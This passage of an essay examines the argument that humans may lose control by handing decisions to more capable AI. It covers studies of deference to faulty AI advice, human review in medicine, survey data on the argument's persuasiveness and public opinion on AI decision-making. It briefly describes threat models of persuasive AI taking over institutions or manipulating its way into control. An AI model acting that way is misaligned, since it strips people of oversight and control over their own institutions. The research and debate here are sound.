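None of this answers the inferiority argument directly, because a teacher or chess player can earn a good living without any influence over the long-term future. But if the law reserved certain decisions for humans, such as whether to pass a law, order a military attack or change the goals of the AI systems that run public services, people would keep some of the means that Sienicki and Sienicki consider essential, even if few had ordinary jobs. This would protect human control only if the people making these decisions used their own judgement instead of approving whatever the AI recommended.

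### Do people still use their own judgement?

Experiments show that people can rely heavily on AI even when it is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which participants had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. Access nearly eliminated their willingness to withhold an answer. When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. They also felt much more confident. Paying participants for accuracy made them rely on the AI less and override it more often, but only partly solved the problem. Because the experiments deliberately used bad advice, they cannot show how often deference causes harm when AI is usually right. The effect of payment suggests that people could still judge for themselves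 when they had a reason to.

Faulty AI can make professionals' decisions worse too. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study in which 48 physicians used an AI system that interpreted heart sounds and increasingly malfunctioned. Their diagnoses got worse as the system became less reliable, even when they had to make their own classification first and even when human performance was better than the AI's. Their confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI. *From model failure to system harm* summarizes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce this loss.

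Both studies tested what happens when AI fails. The evidence is mixed on whether a human checker improves a system that works well. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* cites a review in which teams of physicians and AI did better than either alone, and reports that endoscopists with AI assistance find more precancerous growths in the colon. A 2026 meta-analysis described in *From model failure to system harm* found that the benefits of working with large language models depended on the task and were often uncertain.

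*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation study, found no significant difference between physicians with AI help and the AI alone. The odds ratio was 1.24 in favour of the physicians (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 3.44), so the data are compatible with their odds of success being anywhere from less than half to more than three times those of the AI alone.

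A simple calculation shows why the value of a checker may decline as AI improves. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The reviewer improves accuracy only if

*c* × (1 − *a*) > *f* × *a*.

Suppose a human reviewer corrects 40% of an AI's errors and spoils 3% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, review raises accuracy to 85.6%. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to about 95.9%. Once the AI is right more than about 93% of the time, a hospital that cared only about average accuracy would remove the reviewer, as the inferiority argument predicts. It might still keep her if she caught the rare errors that kill people, or if it wanted staff who could take over when the system failed.

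Those staff need practice. According to EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warned in an August 2026 position paper that long periods of automation may erode the skills needed to supervise AI. They also argued that people may pay less attention when an AI agent repeatedly asks for their approval.

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes the Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found workers moving into such supervisory roles. The researchers interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers at large employers in healthcare, finance, retail and manufacturing. Some customer service staff, for example, had stopped talking to customers and started overseeing conversations between customers and a bot. Some supervisors only did the tedious work of reading AI output, while others did the more skilled work of interpreting information and solving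 problems. Armstrong and Shah stress that employers have considerable choice over which kind of job they create. That is some evidence against the idea that competition forces every firm to automate in the same way, but it comes from interviews about early experiments at big companies. The study can't show whether firms will still have that choice once rivals have automated more, or how often supervisors overrule the AI.

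The largest body of evidence on how people use AI outside the laboratory is Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to sort the conversations and rate them on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements or value-laden actions were rarer, but each type occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

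The rates by subject are more informative than the overall rate. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these distortions, compared with less than 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. People can evidently delegate much technical work without giving up judgements about what they value, which supports Grace and Young's software objection. But some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages word for word and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". According to the inferiority argument, people will delegate because AI is more competent, yet these users gave up decisions in which their own feelings should have counted most.

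Moderate and severe cases also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and a change in who gives feedback could explain it. They looked at single conversations with one company's product, so they couldn't follow a person's reliance on AI over months or see most of what people did afterwards. They also distinguish the effects they measured from the more permanent loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. One possible link they suggest is that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

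## How readers and the public responded

Readers voted on Grace and Young's arguments in polls that came with the August 2024 post. Grace and Young also surveyed Americans recruited online and published the results three weeks later. In the survey, the inferiority argument ranked in the middle for how much it raised people's estimates of the danger, but too few people saw each argument for the ranking to mean much.

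### The reader polls

Grace and Young placed a poll under each argument on the AI Impacts blog. On LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about risks from AI, readers voted by reacting to comments, and the question each time was "do you find this argument compelling?" Neither version of the post includes a tally in its text, and the later report on the survey doesn't mention the votes. The comments are more informative about what readers thought.

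Few responses address the inferiority argument directly. The clearest is a separate LessWrong post, *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, whose author thinks the risk is real but far off. They find the second-species argument "vibe-based" and the inferiority argument largely a rehash of it. The main difference between the two arguments is delegation, but the four-step summary of the inferiority argument covers it in a single line, so a quick reader could easily miss it.

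Other comments relate to the argument without naming it. One commenter in the AI Impacts thread on LessWrong worried that very persuasive AI could take over institutions, a risk the list seemed to leave out. They also thought that some powerful people were already more eager to give power to AI than to clever humans. The comment is close to the longer wording of the inferiority argument, in which AI systems also gain control of decisions by manipulation.

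Another reader questioned the comparison with companies. Governments already struggle to tax multinational corporations, which can pay accountants to find gaps in the rules and give money to politicians. A company with advanced AI could put far more intelligence into finding such gaps, so the methods that restrain today's companies might work less well.

A more hopeful reader thought Grace and Young had chosen weak counterarguments, and suggested others. One was that a few similar companies dominate AI, so competition may be less intense than people fear. Another was that AI could make agreements easier to enforce. An AI inspector whose design every party could examine might monitor a rival's weapons programme from inside and report violations without revealing other secrets. If that worked, countries could agree to leave certain decisions to humans and check each other's compliance. However,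 they would have to trust an AI system with a sensitive judgement in order to limit what they handed over to other AI systems.

When readers commented, expert opinion appeared to rank lowest on LessWrong, which surprised one of them. Another, explaining their dislike of it, wrote that AI experts had mostly dismissed the idea of human-level AI in the past, and that a small change in the question could shift their forecasts by 20 years. A third said that knowing what experts believe doesn't help anyone understand the danger or find a solution. These are reasons for well-informed people to discount expert opinion, and they may not apply to someone new to the subject.

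Several people objected to the question. On the AI Impacts blog, one reader pointed out that it did not separate whether an existential risk is possible from whether it is likely. This reader had voted on whether each argument made catastrophe likely, and so had often answered no. Someone who found the same argument just as strong could answer yes if they took the question to be about whether catastrophe was possible. A LessWrong reader similarly thought all ten arguments gave cause for concern, but on very different scales.

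Readers there discussed better measures. One proposal was to ask what probability of an existential catastrophe each argument would support on its own. Another was to measure changes in odds, because the same evidence changes people's probabilities by different amounts depending on where they start. An argument that doubles the odds raises a probability of 50% to about 67%, but raises one of 99% only to about 99.5%. The reader who suggested odds doubted that people could assign them to questions like these.

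### A survey of about 570 Americans

The LessWrong voters were also an unusual group, and one commenter asked what the public would find most concerning. Grace and Young had already been running a survey on that, and they were curious whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade other people. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, they call the survey "small and scrappy" and say it was done without careful analysis or error checking.

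About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Grace and Young recruited them through Positly, an online service that finds participants for studies, and as far as they could recall, the only requirement was being in America. Participants first gave a p(doom), their stated probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or "be substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven arguments, said whether it was understandable, commented on it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a p(doom) again.

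Ten of the eleven arguments came from the list, and the other was a control that said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Grace and Young introduced it like the rest, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. If the real arguments persuade people by their content, they should raise p(doom) more than the control does.

Answers to the p(doom) question averaged 24%, well above the median of 11%, because a minority gave very high figures. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. For the ten real arguments, the average rise was about 1.3%, presumably in percentage points.

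With 500 people, those shares come to about 100 who moved up and 75 who moved down. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time. The survey is therefore only modest evidence that reading an argument raised people's estimates.

Counterarguments seem to have made a larger difference. When Grace and Young printed them below the argument, 21 people lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If the 28 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 80. But these 40 people took part in different rounds from the main sample, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed.

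A reader of the AI Impacts blog suggested following each counterargument with a response, to see whether people were weighing the objection or just reacting to its existence. This matters for the inferiority argument because the post gives two objections to it, about software and companies, and no replies. The main round had the opposite problem, because it measured how people responded to a one-sided case that they had no time to discuss or look into.

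### Where the inferiority argument came

Grace and Young describe the order in words and leave the figure for each argument to a chart and a linked data set. By how much the arguments raised p(doom), they fell roughly into these groups:

| Effect on p(doom) | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Strongest rise | Human non-alignment, catastrophic tools, loss of control via speed |
| Middle | Second species, competent non-aligned agents, loss of control via inferiority |
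| Weak | Powerful black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics, music control |
| Weakest | Expert opinion |

Human non-alignment is the argument that AI could give some people enough power to create a future that most others would consider catastrophic. Catastrophic tools is the argument that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and let more people use them. AI Impacts describes the strongest group of arguments as normal human processes getting out of control and the middle group as bad new agents.

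The inferiority argument doesn't fit the second description well. None of its four steps involves bad agents, and delegation is a normal human process. If Americans are more worried by human processes than by hostile machines, the argument should have done better than it did. Perhaps participants took "humans will lose control" to mean a machine takeover, as the LessWrong reply's author did. The groups may also be due to chance, since the sample was small.

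### How much the ranking can bear

About 45 people saw each argument in the main round. If 20% of them raised their p(doom), the standard error of that share is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 45) ≈ 0.06,

or 6 percentage points. Nine people out of 45 moving up would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 8% to 32%. For two arguments to differ clearly, the gap would have to be about 17 points, such as 9 people moving up for one and 17 for the other. Eleven arguments also make 55 possible pairs. Even if all eleven were equally persuasive, two or three of those pairs would probably pass the usual 5% test for a real difference.

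Averages are also unreliable, because a single answer can shift them. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then lowered their p(doom) from 26% to 0%. In a group of 45, that answer alone would lower the average by about 0.6 percentage points, almost half the average rise in the main round. Grace and Young found many such combinations hard to understand.

The way people entered their answers also affected how often those answers changed. Some typed a number into a text box, some moved a slider and others pressed a button for a range, such as 5–25%. People using the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Some of those changes therefore didn't reflect a change of mind. Buttons could hide real changes, since a person could go from 6% to 24% and still press the same button.

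Buttons also produced substantially lower starting estimates. Young suggested that the choices "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable or more socially acceptable. Grace and Young converted each range to a single number using something like the geometric mean, which for 5–25% is √(5 × 25), or about 11%. The survey's median p(doom) is also about 11%, so it may partly reflect how they coded that one button.

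The most awkward result is for the music control, which ranked third from the bottom for raising p(doom), roughly where an irrelevant argument belongs, but third from the top for being compelling. All eleven arguments had average ratings between 2 and 3. Participants may have found it convincing that AI will make a lot of music without thinking this threatened anybody. If so, the ratings for the other arguments are equally hard to interpret. A high rating for the inferiority argument could mean only that the participant expects AI to become good at making decisions.

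Changes in p(doom) avoid this problem but share another, because Grace and Young did not define "substantially disempowered". People would disagree about whether a future in which AI runs most companies and public services, while humans live comfortably and still vote, is substantial disempowerment or progress. This ambiguity affects the inferiority argument more than most because the argument describes that kind of future. The question also combined extinction and disempowerment into one number, so a participant who came to expect a loss of control but became less afraid of extinction might have given the same answer as before.

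### Persuasion and truth

Even a survey of 50,000 people would rank the arguments only by how much they changed minds. People who already expect AI to take over most decisions, and think this would be bad, will have accounted for that in their first answer, so the inferiority argument gives them no reason to change it, however sound it is. A weaker argument might change their answer a lot if it describes a danger they had never considered.

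The expert-opinion argument shows how much a participant's starting estimate matters. The argument was that experts put substantial credence, for example 5%, on human extinction. A participant who trusted the experts would sensibly lower an estimate of 24% but raise one of 1%. A reader on the AI Impacts blog suggested that this could explain why the argument came last. It may have been quite persuasive but led people to lower their estimates.

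The same reader doubted that people believed their first answers. If the typical American really expected a one-in-nine chance of catastrophe, the reader thought, the world would look quite different. People do neglect risks they sincerely think are large, so their behaviour doesn't prove that they disbelieved their answers. But if many first answers were guesses, a small change in them is weak evidence that anyone's beliefs changed.

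*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, reports a test of several essays about AI risk. The results were too noisy to give much evidence that any essay was more persuasive than another on any step of the argument, even though some essays concentrated on particular steps. Readers objected less than the blogger had expected to the claim that AI will eventually become superintelligent.

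### Who should have the final say?

More recent polls asked Americans directly about giving decisions to AI, and most people were against it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers 5,154 adults surveyed in July and August 2026. For each of five decisions (who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment), fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involved at all. About a third would let it assist with hiring. The researchers drew the sample from an online panel using quotas and reweighted it to match the population, so small differences between the figures may not be real. YouGov (2026) found that 23% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. A March 2026 Quinnipiac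 University poll asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. According to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*, 81% still wanted both AI and a human, and 3% would rely on AI alone.

The question about scans almost directly tests the inferiority argument's second step, in which people hand over decisions to AI because it decides better. Nearly everyone declined to hand over a decision where accuracy could save their life. But they didn't reject the AI, and a hospital could satisfy the 81% by having a doctor sign whatever the system reported.

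Public preferences may also have little effect on who decides. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, and 31% of workers said their job required them to use AI. Job applicants have no say in how an employer hires and may not know that AI was involved. About three quarters of respondents wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to evaluate people or make decisions about them.
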